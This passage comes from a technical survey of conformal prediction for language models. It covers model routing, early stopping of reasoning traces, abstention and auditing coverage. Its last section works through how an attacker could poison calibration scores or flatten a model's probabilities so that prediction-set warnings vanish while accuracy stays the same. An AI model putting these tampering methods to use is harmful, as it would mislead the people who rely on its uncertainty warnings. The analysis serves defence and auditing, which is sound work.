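system error ≤ α + P(passed on and the reasoning model is wrong).

Calibration does not limit the last term, because CP-Router never runs the reasoning model on the calibration questions. The reasoning model in the table was wrong 56% of the time on GPQA, and no choice of α would reveal this.

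*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) criticises CP-Router on the same grounds and directly calibrates the failure rate among questions kept on the cheap model. A failure is a question that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one would have got right. The router is a small classifier that uses only the question's text, so the system can choose a model before running either.

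The tests of the router used Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, neither of which is a reasoning model. On GSM8K, with a target failure rate of 30%, the router kept 36.7% of questions and failed on 28.0% of those. A threshold tuned on validation data without a safety margin had a failure rate of 31.7%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with a target of 20%, the router kept 90.3% of questions, failed on 19.1% of those and cut costs by 87%.

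These targets are lenient. Keeping every MMLU question would have produced a failure rate of about 22%, so the certified threshold was only slightly safer than using no router. Failures under this threshold also make up 17% of all questions, a large loss of accuracy for the savings. The results come from a single split of the data.

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) switches between thinking and non-thinking modes and calibrates the switch with an upper confidence bound on the resulting performance loss. A later version, *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026), measures this loss against the thinking model's output, not the correct answer. If the loss is at most 5 percentage points and the thinking model is wrong on 20% of questions, the whole system is wrong on at most 25%. The user has to estimate the thinking model's error rate separately. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning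 Models* (2026) points out that the original guarantee averages over all questions, so the losses could occur mainly in one subgroup of questions.

### Stopping a trace early

A reasoning model often reaches its answer long before it stops writing. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupted Qwen3-32B at several points while it solved a word problem asking how old Allen would be in ten years. The correct answer was 109. The model answered 99, Allen's current age, after 0 and 128 tokens, and then 112 and 119. It answered 109 from 512 tokens onwards, but the full trace ran to 1,060 tokens. Stopping at 512 would have saved about half the reasoning, but a rule that stopped when two successive answers agreed would have stopped at 128 with the wrong answer.

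Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, choose stopping thresholds by the risk a user will accept. At regular points in the trace, the system forces a provisional answer and computes a signal, such as the model's confidence in that answer. It stops and returns the answer if the signal reaches an upper threshold. It stops and gives up if the signal falls to or below a lower threshold, which rises as the model uses more tokens:

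λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB))),

where ω is the number of tokens used, B is the token budget, l and u are the curve's lowest and highest values, and c and s set its slope and position. Suppose l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5, c = 0.001 and the budget is 10,000 tokens. The trace then needs a confidence above 0.04 at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000. A trace stuck at 0.6 would stop after about 5,700 tokens.

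Each threshold has its own loss. The upper loss is 1 if the system stops at the upper threshold with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. If the system gives up, the lower loss is the share of steps, from the current one to the end of the budget, at which the model would have had the correct answer. For example, if the system gives up at step 6 of 10 and the model would have been right only at steps 9 and 10, the loss is 2/5.

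To calibrate a threshold, the user averages its loss over n labelled questions and adds a margin for sampling error. The threshold passes if

average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε,

where ε is the accepted risk and δ the chance that the calibration misleads. Among the thresholds that pass, the procedure picks the one that wastes the fewest steps. In practice Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first and then the lower one.

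The main test uses 50 calibration questions. With δ = 0.05, this gives a margin of 17.3 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 15% target, even with no errors. An exact binomial bound would also be valid, because the upper loss is always 0 or 1, and it would be only 5.8% after no errors in 50 questions.

The margin is valid for one threshold chosen in advance, and the paper notes that searching over many candidates requires a larger margin. The experiments used the single-threshold margin, although allowing for a choice among four signals would raise it to 20.9 points. Even so, the test risks for Qwen3-8B on AIME problems stayed below their targets across 40 random splits. Without any margin, many individual splits exceeded the target.

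Both losses average over all questions. If 20 of 100 questions stop at the upper threshold and 8 of their answers are wrong, the upper risk is 8%, although the error rate among those 20 is 40%. Questions that reach neither threshold run to the end of the budget, and their errors count towards neither risk.

The lower threshold can also raise the error rate among the answers a user sees. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the lower threshold removes 20% of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. Of the 53 answers left, 8 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. An appendix to the paper presents this as a way for the upper guarantee to break. It would break a guarantee on the error rate among returned answers, but the upper loss is calibrated on errors across all questions. Giving up never adds a wrong answer, so that loss can only fall, in this case from 10 errors per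 100 questions to 8.

The paper presents its token savings as curves, without percentages. The savings depended on how many questions the model could solve. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never became confident enough to stop, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. One of the signals for Qwen3-8B came from a classifier that the team had trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The AIME evaluation covered the same years plus 2025, so that signal's advantage may not carry over to new problems.

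Dong and colleagues give percentages and use a different risk. They bound the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly and early stopping does not. Early stopping can also gain questions, when further reasoning would have abandoned a correct answer, so

drop in accuracy = share lost − share gained ≤ share lost.

This risk ignores questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, whereas the upper loss in *Conformal Thinking* counts every wrong early answer. This risk better measures the harm done by stopping, but it is less informative about whether an answer is right.

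Dong and colleagues used Learn Then Test to certify two kinds of stopping rule: a classifier based on features of the provisional answers, and a fixed token budget for every question. At a 5% risk target, the classifier saved 22.7% of tokens and the fixed budget 20.5%, averaged over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the classifier saved 50.6% and the fixed budget 33.6%. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the classifier saved 14.3 percentage points less than the fixed budget. Savings relative to full reasoning are therefore little reason to prefer an elaborate stopping rule, which should be compared with a certified fixed budget. The certificates also depended on the workload. When the team moved rules from one benchmark to another, the risk exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs.

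### Accepting one answer or none

A user who wants a single answer can let the system abstain. In *COIN* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Duan and colleagues accept the model's answer only if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold t. COIN guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the long-run share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most α. They call this long-run share the false discovery rate, although that term strictly means the expected share.

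Suppose a fixed threshold accepts m calibration answers, of which w are wrong. If the questions are independent draws, each accepted answer has the same unknown probability R of being wrong, and w follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the largest R that satisfies

P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) ≥ δ.

This bound comes from solving the binomial test in Learn Then Test for the error rate, so it falls below the true rate in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Software can compute it directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(w + 1, m − w) distribution.

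With 200 accepted answers and 8 errors, the observed error rate is 4%. The chance of seeing 8 or fewer errors depends on the true rate:

| True error rate R | Chance of 8 or fewer errors in 200 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 32.7% |
| 6% | 14.7% |
| 7% | 5.6% |
| 7.1% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 1.8% |

At δ = 0.05 the upper bound is therefore about 7.1%, so the threshold passes at α = 0.10 but fails at α = 0.05. To pass at α = 0.05, the 200 accepted answers could include at most four errors. COIN also has a version that uses the margin from *Conformal Thinking*. That version gives a bound of 12.7% here, so the threshold would fail even at α = 0.10.

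COIN's formula selects the largest threshold such that the bound is at most α at that threshold and at every stricter one. This is fixed-sequence testing, but the strictest thresholds accept very few answers, and even ten accepted answers with no errors give a bound of 26%. At α = 0.10, a threshold must accept at least 29 answers to pass. The user should therefore choose in advance a starting threshold that is likely to accept enough answers.

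The paper's practical instructions are instead to pick the largest threshold that passes, assuming that the error rate rises with the uncertainty score. This makes an unsafe threshold more likely to pass by luck. Uddin and Bauer search in a similar way, and mention a stricter sequence that does not need this assumption.

In COIN's tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. At a target error rate of α = 0.15, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers, 36 points more than conformal alignment, an earlier method, and the error rate among accepted answers averaged 14.2%. On TriviaQA, the average was 12.6%. On CommonsenseQA, the error rate levelled off at 16.5% for targets of 0.19 and above because the system was accepting every answer, so at those targets the certificate does not help the user choose between answers.

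COIN sometimes scored higher for keeping correct answers with its looser bound than with the Clopper–Pearson bound. With Vicuna-13B at α = 0.25, the scores were 92% and 79%. The scoring rule probably explains the difference, because it counts a trial as zero if the test error exceeds the target. The Clopper–Pearson version has test error closer to the target, so it exceeds the target more often by chance. The looser bound cannot itself allow a more lenient threshold on the same data because it is never lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound.

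The models wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so these results are little evidence about large reasoning models. COIN would also have difficulty with unanimous wrong answers. In the earlier example with 99 calibration questions, even the strictest threshold on an agreement score accepts all 92 unanimous answers. Of these, 12 are wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 20%. This exceeds α = 0.10, so COIN would abstain on every question, including those the model would answer correctly, but the user would at least see the failure.

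### Which error each decision controls

| Decision | Signal | Controlled quantity | Uncontrolled quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch models (CP-Router) | Size of the cheap model's prediction set | Share of all questions whose set misses the answer, if α is fixed in advance | Error rate among kept questions; the reasoning model's errors |
| Switch models (Uddin and Bauer) | Classifier score from the question's text | Share of kept questions that only the expensive model would get right | Questions that both models get wrong |
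| Stop and answer (Conformal Thinking) | Confidence, or another signal from the trace | Share of all questions that get a wrong early answer | Error rate among early answers; errors at the budget limit |
| Stop and give up (Conformal Thinking) | The same signal, against a rising threshold | Average share of remaining steps with a correct answer | Number of questions left unanswered |
| Stop early (Dong and colleagues) | Features of provisional answers, or a token count | Share of all questions lost by stopping | Errors that full reasoning would also make |
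| Abstain (COIN) | Uncertainty score of a single answer | Error rate among accepted answers | Share of questions answered; correct answers withheld |

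## Checking that the guarantee holds in use

Even without an attacker, a calibrated system's coverage can miss its target in deployment because of its single threshold, the live questions it receives or the way its answers are judged. An audit can check, in order, the sample sizes, the coverage within groups, the match between calibration and live questions, and the accuracy of the judge.

### How much one calibration set can vary

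The coverage of a fixed threshold is the share of future questions whose correct answer scores at or below it. Suppose the scores are independent draws without ties, and replace each one by its percentile among all future scores. The percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold's percentile is its coverage. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

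coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

Its mean is k/(n+1), the probability from the original proof. Its variance is close to α(1−α)/(n+2), so quadrupling the calibration set roughly halves the spread. At α = 0.10:

| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(91, 10) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
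| Middle 95% of calibration sets | 83.6% to 95.1% | 88.1% to 91.8% |
| Chance of coverage below 87% | 15% | under 0.2% |
| Rank needed for 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage | 96 | 916 |
| Average coverage at that rank | 95.0% | 91.5% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration questions for most purposes. The last two rows follow Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026), which inverts the Beta distribution to find the least strict rank that meets a target with a chosen confidence. Reaching that confidence requires about five points of extra coverage with 100 questions and about 1.5 points with 1,000, and the extra coverage makes the sets larger.

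The auditor then measures coverage on m fresh questions with known answers, which adds noise of its own. As *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows, the measured coverage follows a Beta-binomial distribution, whose variance is roughly

α(1−α) × (1/n + 1/m).

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of empirical coverage for exchangeable data, so the data need not be independent.

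The number of test questions needed to detect a three-point shortfall depends on what the auditor wants to know. To check whether this particular threshold covers less than 90%, the auditor only has to account for test noise. If true coverage is 87%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the shortfall only 22% of the time with 100 questions, 80% of the time with about 670, and 90% of the time with about 950.

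An auditor testing whether the procedure is faulty must also allow for an unlucky calibration set. Detecting an average shortfall of three percentage points with 80% power takes about 2,000 test questions when the calibration set has n = 1,000. A single calibration set of n = 100 isn't enough to tell, however large the test set, because 15% of such sets give coverage below 87% even when the procedure is sound.

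Repeated random splits help answer this second question. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend at least 100, while CoRAP's published results used eight trials. The auditor can store the scores so that the model runs only once per question. But random splits of one question bank are exchangeable by construction, so they can expose a coding error but not a difference between the bank and live traffic. The final audit therefore needs questions from actual use.

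### Coverage within groups

Overall coverage of 90% is compatible with a system that fails on half of its hard questions. If a tenth of the questions are hard and have 50% coverage, the rest need only 94.4%:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 90%.

A failure this large is easy to see if the auditor looks for it. Among 1,000 test questions, about 100 would be hard, and 50 successes out of 100 give a 95% interval of 40% to 60%. Smaller gaps take more data to detect. If hard questions had 80% coverage, 80 successes out of 100 would give an interval of 71% to 87%, which excludes the target. With only 10 hard questions, 8 successes would give an interval of 44% to 97%, which includes it.

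Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reporting the lowest coverage in any group. They also suggest grouping questions by set size, which requires no list of topics and shows whether small sets are as reliable as users assume. When there are many groups, the lowest measured coverage can be well below the true coverage by chance. If 20 groups of 50 questions all had true coverage of 90%, the lowest measurement would typically be about 82%.

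No audit can extend this check to every individual question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that exact guarantees of coverage for each individual question are impossible without assumptions about the data.

The calibration set almost never contains the exact question being asked. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage on every possible four-option question, whatever the distribution. If someone changed the correct answer to a question outside the calibration set, the method would return the same prediction set, but the guarantee would still have to hold for the new answer. Since any of the four options could be correct, each would have to be in the prediction set at least 90% of the time. The average prediction set would then contain at least 3.6 options, the same as with a purely random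 score.

Setting a separate threshold for each named group can still guarantee 90% coverage on average within each group, provided the system can tell which group a question belongs to without knowing the correct answer. Questions can therefore be grouped by topic, language, length or another model's difficulty rating, but not by whether the model gets them wrong.

If a group makes up a tenth of 1,000 calibration questions, its own threshold is set from only about 100, and its coverage has a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the shared threshold was too strict for the group, switching to its own will also make its prediction sets larger. When a question belongs to several groups, using the most lenient of their thresholds keeps the guarantee for all of them but also makes the sets larger.

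### Ordinary changes that break exchangeability

Coverage can fall below its target when a model gets questions on topics that were not in the calibration data. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models on 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half of the pairs were below it.

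A model update changes the score function, so the calibration scores and the live scores no longer measure the same thing. The old threshold may then exclude correct answers, even if the new model is more accurate. For example, the new model may be right more often but more confident when it is wrong, which gives the correct answer a worse score on the questions it misses.

Changing the sampling temperature has a similar effect. Ashby and colleagues explain that temperature sharpens or flattens a model's token probabilities without changing their order. Take the divisor question, with option probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05 and a LAC threshold of 0.81, which admits any option with a probability of at least 0.19:

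| Temperature | 24 | 18 | 30 | 12 | Set at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.863 | 0.099 | 0.032 | 0.006 | {24} |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.210 | 0.120 | 0.050 | {18, 24} |
| 2 | 0.434 | 0.252 | 0.191 | 0.123 | {18, 24, 30} |

The top answer is 24 in every row, but the set grows from one option to three. With answer frequencies from a reasoning model, temperature affects every token of the trace, so it can also change the ranking of the answers.

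The reasoning budget matters for the same reason. A smaller budget cuts off long traces, which probably affects hard questions most. A larger budget can also cause problems. Mei and colleagues found that extra reasoning on obscure factual questions made models more confident in their wrong answers.

Calibration questions that the model saw in training cause a subtler failure, because their low scores pull the threshold down. Suppose the model has memorised 30% of a large calibration set, and those questions score near zero. At α = 0.10, the threshold needs to cover only 60 of the remaining 70 percentage points, so coverage on new questions is 60/70, or about 86%. An audit that draws its test questions from the same bank would still measure 90%. Using questions written after the model's training data was collected avoids this problem.

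### What reweighting can repair

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in the mix of questions. Suppose easy and hard questions each make up half of the calibration set, but 80% of live questions are hard. A threshold that covers 98% of the easy questions and 82% of the hard ones averages 90% on the calibration set and 85.2% in use. The weighted method counts each calibration score according to how much more common such questions are in live traffic:

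weight = share of live questions / share of calibration questions.

The weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for easy questions and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for hard ones. The new question gets a weight too, which replaces the "+1" in the standard method. The threshold rises until weighted coverage reaches 90%, for example, with 99% coverage on easy questions and 87.75% on hard ones.

The guarantee holds if the user knows the weights, the same question would have the same distribution of correct answers in calibration and in use, and the model and its settings stay fixed. Reweighting can't correct for a model update, a new temperature or a new reasoning budget. After any of these changes, the user has to rerun the calibration questions and compute new scores. An existing answer key still works, but labels for the old reasoning traces don't carry over, because the model writes new traces. Reweighting also can't help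 with a topic that is missing from the calibration set.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, the 1,000 calibration questions have an effective sample size of about 735.

For free text, the weights are hard to estimate because there are so many possible prompts. Lin and colleagues turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from live ones and compute the weights from its probabilities. The method needs a batch of live prompts but not their answers. It replaces the new question's weight with the largest calibration weight to prevent one unusual prompt from producing a useless set.

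Their bounds on the effective sample size imply that, at α = 0.10, the sets always contain every option, and are therefore uninformative, when the effective sample size is below 9, and never do when it is above 81. Between those values, whether they do depends on how uneven the weights are.

The method raised median coverage for all 16 models, with modestly larger prediction sets, and helped most on the subject pairs with the largest shortfalls in coverage. It does not fully restore the 90% guarantee, because the proven lower bound is 90% minus a term for how differently the scores behave on calibration and live questions. Nobody can measure that term without labelled live questions. The tests used multiple-choice questions and older models without long reasoning traces.

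When traffic drifts slowly, the user can instead give recent calibration questions more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for this case:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × Σ (normalised weight of question i) × εᵢ,

where εᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the distribution behind calibration question i differs from the current one. If every εᵢ is 0.05, a 90% target guarantees only about 80%. The true values are unknown, so the bound mainly supports discounting old data. A discount of 1% per question leaves an effective sample of at most about 199, however long the history.

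### Declining questions that look unusual

Another response to shift is to withhold a set when a question looks unlike the calibration data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, measure the model's uncertainty u on each question by how widely it spreads probability over the options. They then compute

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uncertainty of at least u) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration questions. A small p means that few calibration questions were as uncertain as this one. If 4 of 99 were, p is 0.05, and the system declines to answer at any cut-off of 0.05 or more.

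In the experiments, coverage failed badly when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at an error level of 0.28, sets calibrated on psychology questions missed the correct answer on 83% of maths questions. Filtering reduced the miss rate to 15%. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at an error level of 0.20, sets calibrated on biology questions missed the correct answer on 56% of chemistry questions, and filtering brought the miss rate within the 20% target.

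These improvements depend on declining many questions, and the published tables do not report how many. Before filtering, the sets for maths questions contained the correct answer 17% of the time. After filtering, the figure was 85% for the questions that remained. If the sets did not change, the filter must have removed at least 80% of the maths questions, even if it kept every one whose set contained the correct answer. Declining them may be the right response to a subject that the calibration set does not represent, but it leaves most of the maths questions unanswered.

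The filter can also decline ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues set its cut-off equal to α, so at α = 0.28 it would decline up to 28% of questions even with no shift. A variant, SConU-Pro, counts only calibration questions whose own sets contained the correct answer, which can only lower p. In the worst case, where the calibration questions it leaves out are also the most uncertain ones, it could decline 56% of ordinary questions.

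Another weakness is that the test measures uncertainty, not correctness. If the model is confidently wrong about a new topic, p is high and the question passes. This would happen if a reasoning model repeated the same wrong answer in every sample.

Wang and colleagues also report coverage problems within single subjects. Sampling noise explains these better than violations of exchangeability, the cause they give, because they split each subject's questions at random, which makes the halves exchangeable. With 250 questions in each half and α = 0.10, the Beta-binomial formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.7 points in the miss rate. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on health questions, the observed standard deviation was 2.85 points. The average miss rate over 100 splits was 10.2%, close enough to the 10% target that chance can explain the difference.

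### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows which answers are correct. For open-ended answers and reasoning traces, a language model often judges whether they are correct. The guarantee then applies to this judge's verdicts. If the same judge labels both the calibration set and the test set, the audit will show about 90% coverage no matter how often the judge is wrong.

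Suppose the judge never rejects a correct candidate but accepts 5% of incorrect ones. A set fails in the judge's view only if it contains no correct candidate and the judge accepts none of the incorrect ones, so

true failure rate = judged failure rate / (1 − f),

where f is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate in a set with no correct one. The 5% applies to each candidate, so f rises with the size of the set. If the judge's mistakes are independent and judged coverage is 90%:

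| Incorrect candidates in a failed set | f | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 77.3% |

The error rate rises from 10% to only 10.5% with one candidate, but to more than 20% with 16, the sampling limit in the CoRAP experiments. If the candidates are paraphrases of one flawed argument, the judge will probably treat them alike, and f will stay closer to 5%.

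Judges also reject correct work. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the general relationship:

judged failure rate = b + (a − b) × true failure rate,

where a is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and b is the share of successes that it flags by mistake. With a = 95%, b = 5% and a judged failure rate of 10%, the true failure rate is only 5.6%. Equal error rates in both directions make the system look worse than it is here, because there are many more successes to flag by mistake.

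Feng and colleagues estimate a and b from a small set of human labels, then combine these estimates with a large set of judged labels, allowing a margin for the uncertainty in both. Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%, with the same a and b and 10,000 judged questions. If people labelled 1,000 questions, the judged failure rate must be below 12.7%. If they labelled only 100, it must be below 10.4%, which means a true failure rate of about 6%. Having few human labels therefore makes the test stricter, even when there are many judged labels. The margin also relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when people have labelled only ten failures.

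Errors in an answer key often have a milder effect. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy calibration labels usually make coverage of the true answers too high. If 5% of the keys are wrong at random, the model will typically rank those wrong answers low, which raises the threshold. With a 90% target, in the extreme case where every wrong key falls outside its prediction set, true coverage is 90/95, or 94.7%. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to use a known noise level to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given.

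However, the direction of the effect depends on the kind of error. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) covers cases where noise makes coverage too low. A judge that accepts the model's own plausible mistakes is one such case, because those mistakes already have good scores. A judge from the same model family therefore warrants caution, since it may share the model's misconceptions.

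The judge can also abstain on difficult cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge against human labels so that, with a chosen confidence, its error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a chosen limit. When the judge is uncertain, it first searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it refers the case to a person. The auditor needs to include the person's verdicts on these cases in the calibration set. Dropping the referred cases would remove many of the hardest questions, which would lower the threshold and leave coverage on live questions below the target.

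### What to publish

Coverage and α alone do not tell a user how often the system commits to an answer, or how often it is wrong when it does. Zwart recommends fixing the threshold first, then measuring such rates on a separate set of questions that played no part in choosing it. Each rate is then a simple proportion, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact interval for it. An invented report for four-option questions might look like this:

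| Figure | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error level and guarantee | α = 0.10, marginal coverage |
| Calibration set | n = 1,000, all written after the model's training |
| System | Model version, temperature, reasoning budget and samples per question |
| Coverage on fresh live questions | 900 of 1,000, or 90% (95% interval: 88% to 92%) |
| Sets with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 options | 12, 610, 240, 98 and 40 |
| Empty and full sets | 1.2% and 4.0% |
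| Single-option sets that are wrong | 61 of 610, or 10% |
| Coverage on hard questions | 50 of 100, or 50% (40% to 60%) |
| Coverage on other questions | 850 of 900, or 94% (93% to 96%) |
| Admission check | Match with the answer key; no check of the trace |

Full sets need their own entry because they always count as successes but give the user no information. If a model judges the answers or traces, the last row should name it and give its false-accept and false-reject rates against human labels, with the number of labels used for each rate. The intervals are valid for figures the auditor chose before seeing the results. An auditor who searches 20 groups for a problem should expect about one 95% interval to miss the true value by chance, and should confirm any surprising result on new questions.

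## What an attacker can change without changing accuracy

The audits described so far check for accidental problems. Someone could also deliberately change the reported uncertainty while leaving the model's answers the same, and a check of accuracy would not detect this answer-preserving attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a doctor who uses prediction sets to decide which of a model's predictions need closer attention. An attacker who shrinks the set for a doubtful case removes the warning without changing the diagnosis.

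Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's top answer is right. Coverage and set size also depend on the candidates below the top answer, so they can change while accuracy stays the same. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares training methods meant to make classifiers resist tampered inputs. Two of them improved accuracy under attack but often produced larger prediction sets.

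An attacker can also change a prediction set's contents without changing its size. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, call a set coverage reliable if an attacker cannot remove candidates from it, and size reliable if an attacker cannot add any. If an attacker changes the set {18, 24} to {24, 30}, it is neither coverage reliable nor size reliable, but it still holds two answers.

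The bounds and worked examples below are original derivations unless the text names a source.

### Accuracy as a floor under coverage

Sharpening a model's probabilities shifts weight from the lower-ranked options to the top one. In the earlier temperature example, sharpening shrank the set for the divisor question from {18, 24} to {24}. The smaller set still contains the right answer because the model ranked 24 first. Sharpening reduces coverage only on questions where the model ranks a wrong answer first.

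Suppose a system has 75% accuracy and 90% coverage, and its sets always include the top answer. The top answer is right on 75% of questions, and on another 15% the right answer is elsewhere in the set. An attacker who leaves the top answer in place can remove only that 15%:

largest loss of coverage = coverage − accuracy = 90% − 75% = 15 points.

In the worst case every set holds a single answer, and 25% of the sets are wrong instead of the advertised 10%.

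The floor gives less protection where the model is less accurate. If a tenth of the questions are hard, with 30% accuracy and 80% coverage, an attacker could cut coverage on those questions by 50 percentage points, to 30%, while overall coverage fell by only 5 points.

The accuracy floor on coverage also requires the prediction set to include the model's top answer, which the standard scores do not ensure. If sharpening puts nearly all the probability on one answer and the APS threshold is 0.90, the random draw excludes that answer 10% of the time. For a model with 75% accuracy, coverage then falls to 0.9 × 75% = 67.5%. Always including the top answer restores the floor.

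An attacker can make a system that relies on prediction sets less accurate without changing any model's answers. If an attacker shrank every CP-Router set to one option, the reasoning model would never run, and accuracy on the elementary maths benchmark would drop from 92.4% to the non-reasoning model's 46.9%.

### Flattened probabilities can point either way

Flattening spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose an attacker flattens a question's four options to 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. The top answer is the same as before, but the LAC set depends entirely on the cut-off that calibration produced earlier:

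| Probability needed to enter the set | Options in the set | Coverage if every question looked like this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.26 | 1 | equal to accuracy |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0% |

The same tampering can make a model look totally uncertain, make it look confident, or destroy coverage. If a model usually gave right answers a high probability during calibration, its cut-off is high, and flattening its probabilities leaves its prediction sets empty. A weaker model has a low cut-off, so its sets include every option after flattening.

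Keeping the top option avoids empty sets, but it replaces a visible sign that something is wrong with a single answer that looks like a confident prediction.

APS responds more predictably. With a threshold of 0.90, it would return at least three of the four flattened options, so the question would correctly look uncertain.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers an attacker who alters a classifier's input to enlarge its prediction sets without knowing the defender's error level. Altered inputs can instead make the sets greatly overstate the model's certainty or miss the right answer, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025).

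### Tampered calibration scores

Someone who can edit the calibration data can change the threshold, a single number that applies to every question, without changing the model. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 901, and 99 scores lie above it.

Suppose an attacker replaces 20 of those 99 scores with very low ones. The 901st smallest score in the new list is the 881st smallest in the original, so expected coverage falls to 881/1,001, or 88.0%. Editing the answer key to agree with the model's mistakes on 20 questions would have about this effect. Very high scores push the threshold the other way:

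| Change to the 1,000 scores | Clean scores at or below the threshold | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 901 of 1,000 | 90.0% |
| 20 random scores become very low | 881 of 980 | 89.8% |
| 20 scores above the threshold become very low | 881 of 1,000 | 88.0% |
| All 99 scores above the threshold become very low | 802 of 1,000 | 80.1% |
| 20 random scores become very high | 901 of 980 | 91.8% |
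| 100 scores become very high | all 900 | 100% |

In the last row, only 900 clean scores remain, so the 901st smallest is one of the attacker's. If that score is at least as high as any option's score can be, every set includes every option, so coverage is perfect but the sets don't narrow down the answer.

The loss differs tenfold depending on which scores the attacker replaces. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that if each calibration example is corrupt with probability ε, the failure rate is at most α/(1 − ε). For ε = 2% the bound is 10.2%, which matches the table's second row. The bound does not cover an attacker who picks the high scores. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) covers this case by letting the attacker choose which calibration examples to alter, up to a fixed number.

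*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the corrupt scores tend to be higher than the clean ones, coverage on clean questions stays at or above the target, although the sets may grow. This guarantee does not apply when the corrupt scores tend to be lower.

How much the sets grow or shrink depends on how densely the scores are packed near the threshold. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, study numerical predictions, but their argument about the threshold uses only the distribution of scores. With a large calibration set, random corruption of a share δ, below α, moves the threshold by at most

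δ(1 − α) / ((1 − δ) × r),

where r is the lowest density of clean scores in that region. With δ = 2% and α = 0.10, the limit is 0.018 if r is 1, which is the density of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If r is only 0.1, the limit is 0.18, enough to admit or exclude many candidates.

An attacker needs fewer very high scores to make the prediction sets useless when the questions are open-ended. If the model never samples the right answer to 60 of the 1,000 calibration questions, those questions already have infinite scores, so the attacker needs only 40 more very high scores instead of 100.

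A fall in coverage to 88% would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. About 2% of untampered calibration sets of this size give coverage that low. An auditor would need around 1,470 fresh questions for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall with the same one-sided test as before. If the audit questions had been tampered with in the same way as the calibration set, the audit could show 90% coverage and miss the shortfall.

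### Counting the answers that cross the threshold

Tampering with the model, the input or the context moves the scores and leaves the threshold alone. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, give an exact identity for the result. Let s₀ be the score of a question's right answer without tampering, s₁ its score with tampering, and τ the fixed threshold. Then

lost coverage = P(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀).

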